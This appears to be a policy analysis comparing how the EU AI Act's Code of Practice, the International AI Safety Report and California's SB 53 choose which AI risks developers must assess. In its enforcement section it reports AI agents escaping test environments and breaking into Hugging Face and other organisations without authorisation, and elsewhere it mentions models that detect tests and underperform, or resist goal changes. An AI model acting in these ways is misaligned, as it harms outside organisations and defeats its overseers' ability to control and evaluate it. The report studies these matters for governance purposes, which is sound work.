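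In the documented cases, company tests have mostly influenced the International AI Safety Report, rather than the other way round. The January 2025 edition reports that one developer had raised its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium" after new evidence. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were already testing for this risk, each added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help someone create biological weapons. The Safety Report then used those decisions as evidence.

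Each of the Code's four specified risks has a counterpart among the eight in the Safety Report's 2026 edition, although that edition's section on weapons covers only the chemical and biological parts of CBRN. But the dates make it hard to credit the Safety Report with this resemblance. Its interim version appeared in May 2024. The Bletchley Declaration had already named misuse, control and cybersecurity in November 2023, and OpenAI's first safety framework, published that December, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. EU negotiators also agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so its definition of systemic risk cannot come from the Safety Report. The 2026 edition, whose shorter list matches the Code best, came out seven months after the Code.

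Shared authorship is a more likely explanation for much of the overlap. Bengio, Daniel Privitera (lead writer of the January 2025 edition) and Marietje Schaake (a senior adviser to both editions) were among the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter. Kwan Yee Ng, who wrote for both editions, works at Concordia AI, which co-wrote a Chinese framework for managing frontier risks. These people could have carried ideas from the Safety Report into the other texts, or the reverse, or brought the same views to all of them. The published documents do not show which happened.

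### Disputes over the selection

The rights groups wanted the EU to adopt more of the Safety Report's list, while Roel Dobbe objected to how the report framed the risks on it. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe called the first edition's main conclusions comprehensive and informative but complained that it dealt primarily with technical ways of reducing risk. Dobbe writes from the tradition of system safety, which treats accidents as failures of whole organisations and not only of components, and which distinguishes safety from reliability. A model that summarises medical records correctly every time is reliable, but it can still be unsafe in a hospital where nobody notices that a record belongs to the wrong patient, a problem that testing the model alone would miss.

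The second edition partly meets the objection. Its last chapter is called "Risk management" instead of "Technical approaches to risk management", and it has a new section on making society more resilient to AI failures. Dobbe was one of its informal reviewers and may have influenced these changes, though other reviewers may have asked for the same thing.

The writers say that other assessments, including the UN panel's, cover the six dropped topics. That is a fair answer for some of them. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 has seven domains, which include the environment, economic implications and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But the panel's work also overlaps with the Safety Report's. Bengio co-chairs the panel as well, and it chose loss of control, which the Safety Report already covered, for its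 first thematic brief.

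## The four risks that the EU Code makes mandatory

The 2026 Safety Report covers eight risks but doesn't require developers to test for any of them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risk, but its articles don't name any risk domains. The Code names four, which its signatories must assess for every model that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. They must also look for other systemic risks.

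### A legal duty without a list

The duty depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the Act, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a page in a non-profit's online edition, prints beside the duties themselves. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
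- It can spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on the model and on to their customers.

A model would meet all three if it were the first to let amateurs design a dangerous virus and were built into thousands of products.

Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article as the Official Journal published it on 12 July 2024. Under that version, providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks come from the model's development, release or use. This duty is open-ended, so a provider cannot excuse itself because no article mentioned a risk.

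The Act gives examples only in its preamble. *Recital 110* (Future of Life Institute) first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then turns to dangers that international approaches had identified by then, which include CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, models that copy themselves or train other models, interference with critical infrastructure, harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. A recital helps regulators and courts interpret the articles but imposes no duty, and this one states that its examples are not exhaustive.

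The Code's drafters turned part of this material into a mandatory list, which they shortened between drafts. Three of the four risks on the list, CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, closely match risks in the recital. The fourth, harmful manipulation, includes some of what the recital covers under disinformation and democratic processes. Self-replication appears only as one possible cause of loss of control, and bias and privacy became optional examples.

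### What a signature changes

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the voluntary Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. When the Commission invited providers to sign in 2025, it promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them.

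Signing the Code does not give signatories immunity. Article 55(2) attaches the formal "presumption of conformity" to European harmonised standards, so CSET overstates the Code's legal effect when it applies that phrase to the Code.

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the four risks. In April the Commission's page had listed 28 companies plus xAI. By September eight of the 28 were no longer listed, none of them a leading developer, and one company had been added. Many of the remaining signatories have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply.

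Meta has not signed the Code, and neither have Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Article 55 still applies to them if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

A non-signatory does not formally have to adopt the four risks, but in practice it would need a good explanation for leaving one out. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges non-signatories' alternative approaches.

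### Two routes into an assessment

Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out two ways to determine which risks a signatory has to analyse. The full text is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The open route has three steps. First, the provider lists the risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, using the five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which are the kinds of harm named in Article 3(65). The appendix also gives examples, such as major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to public mental health, economic security and non-human welfare. For this list, the provider must consider research and other information not specific to one model, experience with this model and similar ones, and material from official sources such as the AI Office and its Scientific Panel of independent experts.

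The provider then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. Appendix 1.2 restates the Act's three conditions as "essential characteristics". It also gives six contributing ones:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than safeguards can respond;
- it can set off other risks;
- its effects are hard or impossible to reverse;
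- a few actors or events can do disproportionate damage.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk, divided into 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (what a model tends to do) and 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as its access to tools or the number of its users. The provider uses this analysis to decide which candidates are systemic risks of the model.

The four specified risks in Appendix 1.4 count as identified in every case, even if the provider is sure that its model is incapable of hacking. The provider must analyse each risk, but it may later conclude that the risk is low. It may also use a simpler method than the state of the art if that method can conclusively rule the risk out.

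### What the four entries cover

Each entry in Appendix 1.4 has a core definition followed by more specific content, often introduced by "this includes". Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a non-exhaustive set that is the minimum the term requires.

CBRN covers risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. At a minimum, this includes the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors and the risk that it significantly increases the impact they can achieve. Testing only whether novices can follow a known recipe would neglect the second risk, which concerns what a trained chemist or virologist could do with the model's help. The entry also covers every stage from designing a weapon or material to acquiring, releasing and using it, so a provider cannot test only laboratory knowledge.

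Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" makes this definition broad, closer to the UN panel's than to the Safety Report's. The entry lists possible origins, including misalignment, deception, resistance to having goals changed, self-replication and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems on their own. Unlike the other three entries, it does not describe the victims or the damage, so the provider must work out in its scenarios what an uncontrolled model would do.

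Cyber offence concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. The Code's examples are finding software flaws automatically, writing code to exploit them, using that code in operations and scaling up attacks. The Monterrey intrusion may not count as large-scale or sophisticated, because one person used familiar techniques against one utility. But the minimum again includes lower barriers to entry, and a model that lets many untrained people attempt such intrusions presents a large-scale risk.

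The cyber entry is also about *enabling* attacks, which suggests a human attacker. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without any user asking them to, so loss of control describes that event better. A test of hacking skill is relevant to both entries, but only loss of control calls for evidence about what the model does when nobody has told it to attack.

Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. An adviser bot that steers a single finance minister could qualify, but a chatbot that spreads a false rumour by mistake would not, because the distortion is not strategic. The Code highlights multi-turn conversations and people who do not know they are being influenced, so a benchmark that scores single persuasive messages would miss much of this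 risk.

### Following manipulation to the Model Report

Measure 2.2 requires providers to write scenarios for each identified risk. In one scenario, a political group could give a new model a friendly persona and have it talk privately with hundreds of thousands of voters in the weeks before a referendum. The provider might write only this scenario or add nine more.

Before testing, the provider gathers information that does not depend on its own model. It can review the literature, study past incidents, interview experts or survey the people who might be affected. Measure 3.2 requires the provider to use this information when designing its evaluations. In the referendum case, the testers could use research on how long changes of opinion last to decide whether to question their volunteers again a month later.

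The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration. Appendix 3 also requires "elicitation", technical work to bring out the most that a model can do. The testers must at least match the skills of the people who would misuse the model. For example, if a campaign could fine-tune the model on political speeches, a test of the ordinary chatbot would be too weak. Testers must also minimise the chance that the model detects the test and underperforms.

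Providers must involve independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies when a provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The provider must then allow for the additional uncertainty. The second applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. A provider may use this label for a given risk if it foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A mandatory risk can therefore get a fairly light assessment when the new model is no more capable than an old one.

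The provider next combines the results with its scenarios to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The Code's format requirement allows either numbers or a rating such as "moderate". A probability that the campaign would change the referendum's outcome would be far more informative than such a rating.

Risk acceptance depends on the measurable tiers that the provider has defined in its safety framework. For manipulation, one tier might be a model that shifts opinions as much as trained canvassers do, and a higher tier a model that does so at a hundredth of the cost. The provider must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate may be a date range or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. These estimates give the AI Office some warning before a dangerous model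 exists, if providers forecast honestly and reasonably well.

The provider applies its criteria, with a safety margin, to each risk and to the overall risk. If it finds any of these risks unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary while it adds safeguards and reassesses. The rule covers further development and the provider's own use of the model as well as its release.

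All of this goes into the Model Report. The provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. It also supplies the evaluation results, any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. From the samples, an official could see that the "persuasive" conversations in a manipulation test were short and clumsy, which would not be clear from a summary score. The AI Office can let a provider send the report up to 15 business days late if the provider acts in good faith and sends an interim version. Providers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies. The public may see a summary, but only if publishing it is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk.

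GovAI finds that providers have considerable discretion even in testing for biological risk, one of the domains that developers have tested longest. They use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so officials struggle to compare their results. Listing the domain in the Code has also not settled which version of the model a company should test. Most evaluations are based on the standard public product, and providers less consistently consider trusted-access programmes, in which selected customers get a version of the model under different conditions.

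### How concentration of power can drop out

Concentration of power is assessed only if the provider identifies it as a risk, because it is not one of the mandatory four. If a new model could do most of the clerical, analytical and surveillance work of a state's security services, a leader who controlled it could govern with far fewer officials, and so with fewer people able to refuse an unlawful order. The provider could leave this risk out at several points in the process.

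| Step | How a provider could drop the risk | What counts against doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling candidates | It uses other examples from Appendix 1.1 and omits this one | The appendix names concentration of power among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" |
| Capability condition | It argues that power comes from money, law and armed force, whatever the model can do | The leader can dispense with officials only because this model can replace them |
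| Market condition | It calls the harm political, or expects it only outside the EU | Article 3(65) counts foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and to society |
| Spread across the value chain | It argues that one government's use of one system does not spread | Other governments could buy the same capability through many products |
| Analysis of sources | It finds no "power seizure" capability in Appendix 1.3 | The list is not exhaustive, and it includes autonomy, manipulation, offensive cyber capabilities and the level of human oversight |
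| Final identification | It weighs everything and concludes that the risk is not systemic | The Code calls for good-faith interpretation and precaution where evidence is incomplete |

The provider's best argument rests on the value chain condition. That argument is stronger if the developer's own executives gain power by using a model they never release, because such a model might not enter a value chain at all. Article 55, however, covers risks that stem from development. The capability argument is weaker, at least in this example, because an older model could not have done the officials' work.

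The risk fits several contributing characteristics well. It grows with capability, it would be hard to reverse, and a handful of people could cause it. These characteristics support identifying the risk, but they do not replace an essential characteristic that the provider considers missing.

If the provider identifies the risk, it must produce the same kinds of scenarios, evaluations and estimates as for the four mandatory risks. It may use criteria other than measurable tiers. Such tiers would be hard to define here because the danger depends on courts, armies and civil services as well as on the model.

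Outsiders may find it hard to see that a provider has dropped the risk. The Model Report must describe how the provider identified risks and justify the ones it found, but the Code does not expressly require a reason for every risk the provider considered and rejected. Providers must keep track of key decisions and produce them if the AI Office asks, so an official could request the reasoning on concentration of power. An employee could also raise the matter. The chairs of the safety chapter urged the AI Office in 2025 to open a whistleblower channel, and the office has since launched one, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

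### Practice since enforcement began

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside and how they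 monitor a model in use. The Commission did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

These subjects concern safeguards and procedure more than the choice of risks. Virkkunen did not mention any question about which candidate risks a company had dropped. The Article 55 questions may have covered this, since the requests are not public in full, but so far there is no sign that the open route has received as much official attention as security.

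A second set of requests arose from actual incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control. The requests concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

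According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions directly concern loss of control, and an answer could show whether a mandatory assessment changed after it failed to prevent the event it covered.

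Uuk also reports that several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to check providers' claims. They object that the most demanding duties rely on self-declarations. This objection applies to all four risks, because providers design their own tests and tiers, but it is stronger for the open route, where providers also decide whether there is anything to test.

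The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce considered how evidence from real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such evidence would be valuable for assessing manipulation, because a campaign that unfolds over weeks is easier to observe in use than to reproduce in a laboratory.

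The meeting also covered "marginal-risk clauses" in safety frameworks, which let a company change its safety approach because competitors have released capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This caution makes sense, because a company could otherwise find in testing that its model had reached a dangerous tier for cyber offence and release it anyway by arguing that a rival's model was just as bad.

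The incidents may lead to the first formal cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies, and that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies on 6 December.

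Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research activities. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a view that legal experts had questioned in October. The Commission could argue that the Act applies, because Article 55 includes risks that stem from a model's development. The Code also requires assessments across a model's whole lifecycle, including before release. If the research exemption applies, the duty to assess loss of control would be weakest inside the laboratory, where both models escaped.

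## How the EU list shrank from six risks to four

The first draft of the Code made six risks mandatory. The drafters later folded one of them, automated AI research, into loss of control. They took another, large-scale discrimination, off the mandatory list because they had decided that a mandatory risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Critics, including the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, replied that this misread the law.

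### Four texts in eight months

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, nine of them on the safety chapter. They published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November 2024 and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July. The first draft drew 354 survey responses and the second 336, according to the third draft's opening statement.

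The table compares the four texts. "Candidate" marks a risk that signatories had to take into account in their own search for risks but could decide not to assess further. "Optional" marks a risk they were invited, but not required, to consider.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
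| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Mandatory, as "harmful manipulation" | Mandatory, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research and development | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
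| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional, as "risk to non-discrimination" | Candidate, as "non-discrimination" |
| Privacy | Optional | Candidate | Optional | Candidate |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Absent, but raised as an open question | Candidate | Optional | Candidate |
| Major accidents | Optional | Candidate | Optional | Candidate |
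| Environment | Optional | Candidate | Optional | Candidate |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Candidate |

As the environment row shows, the third draft included environmental risks, but only on the optional list. CDT incorrectly stated in its March 2025 critique that the draft omitted them altogether.

As the mandatory list got shorter, the duty to search for risks beyond it grew overall. The first draft stated only that signatories "may identify further systemic risks". The second draft, in December, required them to consider a second list of risks. The third draft, in March, weakened this to considering such a list "as appropriate". The final text requires a structured search.

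Discrimination became an optional risk in March 2025, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports. Some accounts mistakenly say December 2024, which is understandable because the second draft was the first to divide risks into two ranks, and it put privacy and other fundamental rights in the lower one. But that draft kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the five risks that signatories had to treat as systemic.

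### How automated AI research lost its own entry

The first draft's concern about automated research was that models doing the work of AI researchers could accelerate AI development and lead to dangerous models that nobody had predicted. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a set of comments on that draft, objected that automated research is not itself a risk and at best contributes to other risks.

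In the second draft, the drafters took a similar view. They moved automated research into the entry on human oversight, explaining that capabilities are not risks in themselves. They did not use the capability test that later removed discrimination from the list. Automated research would have passed it easily, since only very advanced models can do a researcher's job.

The merger still changed what a provider has to examine. The December and March texts kept the worry about unpredictable new models, but the final entry mentions models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" only as one way people might lose control of a model. Suppose a company doubles its rate of progress by having its models do most of its research under close human direction. Nobody has lost control of a model, so a provider could reasonably conclude that the entry does not apply, even if the company's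 safety tests can no longer keep up. The final Code still lists the capability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, so a provider should at least notice it.

### The test that removed discrimination

In November 2024 the drafters were still asking the public which criteria make a risk systemic. A month later they published their own. The first was that the risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities", a phrase from Article 3(65) of the Act. Others were practical, such as that major international frameworks should recognise the risk and that model providers should be able to assess it. At this stage the drafters only encouraged signatories to use the criteria when looking for further risks.

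The third draft turned the first criterion into a condition. The drafters wrote that they had "sharpened" the mandatory list to focus on capability-specific risks, and signatories had to add another risk only if it met the same condition. The final text keeps this condition as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. In practice, a risk must come from something that only frontier models can do.

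Help with biological weapons can count as a risk specific to highly capable models, because the additional danger appears when a model becomes good enough to replace an experienced colleague. An old model can recite textbook facts about a pathogen, but a search engine can find those too. Weak models can't work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing or adapt it to the equipment at hand.

An employer might use a model to rank job applications, and the model might mark down people who write in a dialect. A much weaker model could do the same, and so could a simple program trained on the employer's past decisions. The harm becomes large because thousands of employers use the model, whether or not it is the most advanced. The second draft had defined this risk by "model propensities", meaning what a model tends to do, so the risk was already a poor fit for a test of capability.

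CDT disputes this result, citing research on dialect prejudice which found that larger models can be *more* prejudiced against African American English, even though they understand the dialect better. CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) made a similar point about privacy, noting that models memorise more of their training data as they grow.

These findings show that the harms can increase with scale, but that alone does not make them specific to frontier models, and the final Code treats only that specificity as essential.

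Whether a risk passes the test also depends on how narrowly it is described. Weak models can write phishing emails, so cyberattack in general would fail. The drafters avoided this from the second draft onwards by limiting the entry to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. They could have narrowed discrimination in the same way, for example to cases where a model infers someone's ethnicity or illness from subtle cues in ordinary writing and then treats the person differently. That risk would be as capability-specific as cyber offence if only the best models could draw such inferences.

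Taken literally, the test would also stop covering some risks as cheaper models improve. An ability that is rare today will be common in those models within a few years. Help with weapons would then no longer be specific to the most advanced models, though it would be just as dangerous. The Code avoids this by naming CBRN as a risk that signatories must assess regardless of the test.

### What the Act says about reach

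CDT's main legal argument is that the drafters looked only at capability, although Recital 110 of the Act states that systemic risks increase with both capability and reach. An advanced model may become the basis for thousands of products, so even an ordinary bias in it can do a great deal of damage.

Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) went further in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, writing that it "was never the intention" of the agreement to make assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary. The eight signatories included the Act's lead negotiators from four political groups in the European Parliament and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states under the Spanish presidency. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the strict rules cover with which risks providers must assess. In their view, high-impact capabilities help determine which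 models are covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights.

The wording of Article 3(65) favours the drafters. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, which can be due to the models' reach. A risk that meets this second condition through reach must still meet the first. The negotiators' letter quotes the later part of the definition but omits the opening words. Their recollection of what they intended is also weaker evidence than the text they adopted.

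They do have a good argument from the rest of the Act. They point out that the Commission can designate a model because of its size and reach even if it falls below the computing threshold. On a strict reading of the definition, a model designated only for its reach might have no systemic risks for its provider to assess, so the designation would achieve little. Recital 110 also lists discriminatory content, harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risks. The legislators would hardly have listed these if they thought such risks could never qualify.

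The definition is probably best read to mean that discrimination can be a systemic risk but is not always one. On that reading, it justifies leaving discrimination off a list of risks that providers must assess for every model, but not telling providers that they need not look for it. The third draft came close to telling them that, and CDT described it as actively dissuading providers from assessing risks to rights.

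CDT also cites the duty to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under the third draft, a provider might have had to report large-scale discrimination after it happened without having tested for it. This is a sensible objection to the policy, but it does not settle the definition of systemic risk, because an incident can be serious without resulting from a systemic risk.

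### Do other laws cover the remaining risks?

The drafters called the removed risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules on AI systems (the products built on models), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT went through these laws one by one and found gaps in each.

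| Law | What it offers | Gap, according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules on systems | Risk management for high-risk products, such as some hiring tools | Many products are not high-risk, and a product's maker need not manage risks it cannot reduce through its own design |
| GDPR | Limits on the use of personal data, and impact assessments | Its application to AI models remains unsettled, and regulators judge case by case whether a model is anonymous |
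| Digital Services Act | Assessment of systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights | It covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Duties for dominant "gatekeeper" companies | It requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights, and not every model provider is a gatekeeper |

The first gap matters most for the hiring example. The company that sells the ranking tool must manage the risk of discrimination, but it cannot retrain the model the tool uses. The model's provider can retrain it, but under the third draft the provider could decide not to investigate that risk. CDT adds that providers did not have to tell such companies which methods they used to find bias in their training data.

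The drafters' argument is weak as a reading of the AI Act, because Article 55 contains no exception for risks that another law covers. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are also illegal under other laws, and nobody suggested dropping them for that reason. The drafters are right that these laws address much of the problem, and an employer is usually better placed than a model provider to see whether its hiring is unfair. Other laws can justify spending less effort on a risk, but they are not evidence that the risk isn't systemic.

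A related argument was that risks to rights arise mostly in finished products, so the makers of those products should deal with them. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the joint letter to the Commission, answers that these risks also arise from how a provider trains and fine-tunes a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which signed the letter, compares models to car engines, which regulators hold to common safety standards instead of checking each vehicle built around them. The comparison is only partly apt, because the same ranking of applicants can be lawful in one use and unlawful in another. But Article 55 supports the groups' argument, because it covers risks that stem from a model's use as well as its development.

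### Speculative and documented risks

Other objections concerned evidence. In December 2024 Hugging Face argued that the first draft favoured remote dangers over likely ones. It described CBRN risks as remote, loss of control as speculative and lacking a clear threat model, and manipulation as too dependent on context to measure in a model. It thought only cyber offence and discrimination rested on specific accounts of harm, and it had doubts about how to measure even those.

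Hugging Face thought the main omission was accidental harm from hasty use of AI on a huge scale. One of its examples was a worldwide outage like the one a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in 2024, but caused by AI-written code. It proposed sorting risks by how they come about: careless deployment in critical settings, security problems that grow with scale, and abuse that AI makes easier.

CDT Europe made a similar case. It found little evidence that models added much to CBRN or cyber risk, and asked the drafters to rank risks from least to most speculative. It also wanted a broader entry on discrimination that dropped "large-scale", because the term might exclude small minorities, and "illegal", because it depends on unsettled law. It warned that providers would prioritise the listed risks even if the list was not exhaustive.

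The Act gives these critics only limited support. A systemic risk may involve "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, so a risk can qualify before anyone has been harmed. The Act also defines risk by both probability and severity, so an unlikely catastrophe can outrank a common but smaller harm. Recital 110 names weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. But the critics are right that "actual" harm also counts, and nothing in the definition ranks it below foreseeable harm.

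The claim that the listed risks were speculative has weakened because leading developers added biological safeguards in 2025 and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face itself in 2026. Hugging Face's point about accidents has held up better. The final Code names major accidents, but only as a candidate risk.

### The practical case for a short list

Hugging Face suspected that the list followed the safety frameworks of a few large developers, because those companies would agree most easily to risks they already tested for. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, the drafters wrote in their published explanation of the third draft that they aimed to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by using a type of framework that many companies already had. The civil society groups feared that the drafters were under heavy pressure to get as many companies as possible to sign.

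There are sound reasons for this approach. Companies already had threat models, tests and trained staff for weapons and hacking, so a duty to test for them could take effect quickly. Requiring companies to test for a risk that nobody knows how to measure is likely to produce mere paperwork. The same concern appeared in the second draft, which included the question of whether existing work showed that people could assess a risk. A voluntary code also achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign it.

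Existing practice is a poor guide to what the law requires. According to the joint letter, all but one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made no serious attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material. If companies had neglected a risk, the lack of established tests became a reason to keep neglecting it. The Act calls for measures in proportion to the risk, which supports lighter tests for smaller dangers, but whether a risk is systemic under the Act does not depend on what companies currently do.

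The drafters also wanted to limit the number of companies affected. In their statement on the final *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called capability-specificity the "core component" of the Act's definition and asked the Commission to declare that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. This would ease the burden on companies whose models have fallen behind, but also make the Commission less likely to pursue a discrimination case.

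### What the critics got back

Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. But the final text dropped the heading "other types of risks for potential consideration", which had caused much of the anger. It also requires every signatory to consider non-discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse imagery in its own search for risks.

The drafters also changed the possible sources of risk that providers look for inside a model. They added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and gave disregard for those rights as an example of misalignment with human values. They added harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights to the entry on manipulation, but removed the third draft's reference to large-scale fraud.

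The third draft required measurable risk tiers only for the four listed risks. The final text also extends them to any other identified systemic risk for which they are suitable.

Two of CDT's complaints remain unanswered. The capability test still applies, so a provider can consider discrimination, conclude that weaker models discriminate too, and assess it no further. And outside evaluators test only for the risks the provider has identified, so if it has wrongly dismissed discrimination, the Code gives them no task that would reveal the mistake.

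## How California and New York define catastrophic risk

The EU Code requires developers to assess four named risks and to look for others. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois instead use a closed list. Most duties in these laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk", and the laws do not require developers to assess a danger outside its definition, however serious. California wrote the definition in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025, and the other two states copied it in 2026.

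### The definition, part by part

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), lists several conditions, all of which a risk must meet to count as catastrophic.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and come from a developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

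The model must also "materially contribute" to harm above one of two thresholds: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage of more than $1 billion. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The harm must arise "from a single incident", a term the act does not define.

Finally, the incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things:

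- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute's casualty and damage thresholds apply to all three kinds of conduct. A model that escapes its developer's control therefore poses a catastrophic risk in the legal sense only if the escape could foreseeably kill or injure dozens of people or destroy a great deal of property. Summaries sometimes get this structure wrong; Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, presents the thresholds as one of four alternatives.

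The cyber entry is narrower than the Code's because it covers only attacks that a model carries out without supervision. In Monterrey, a person used Claude to attack the water utility. Even if the intruder had reached the pumps and poisoned hundreds of people, the attack would probably have fallen outside this entry. A prosecutor would have to strain the ordinary sense of "meaningful" oversight to argue that an attacker's supervision doesn't count.

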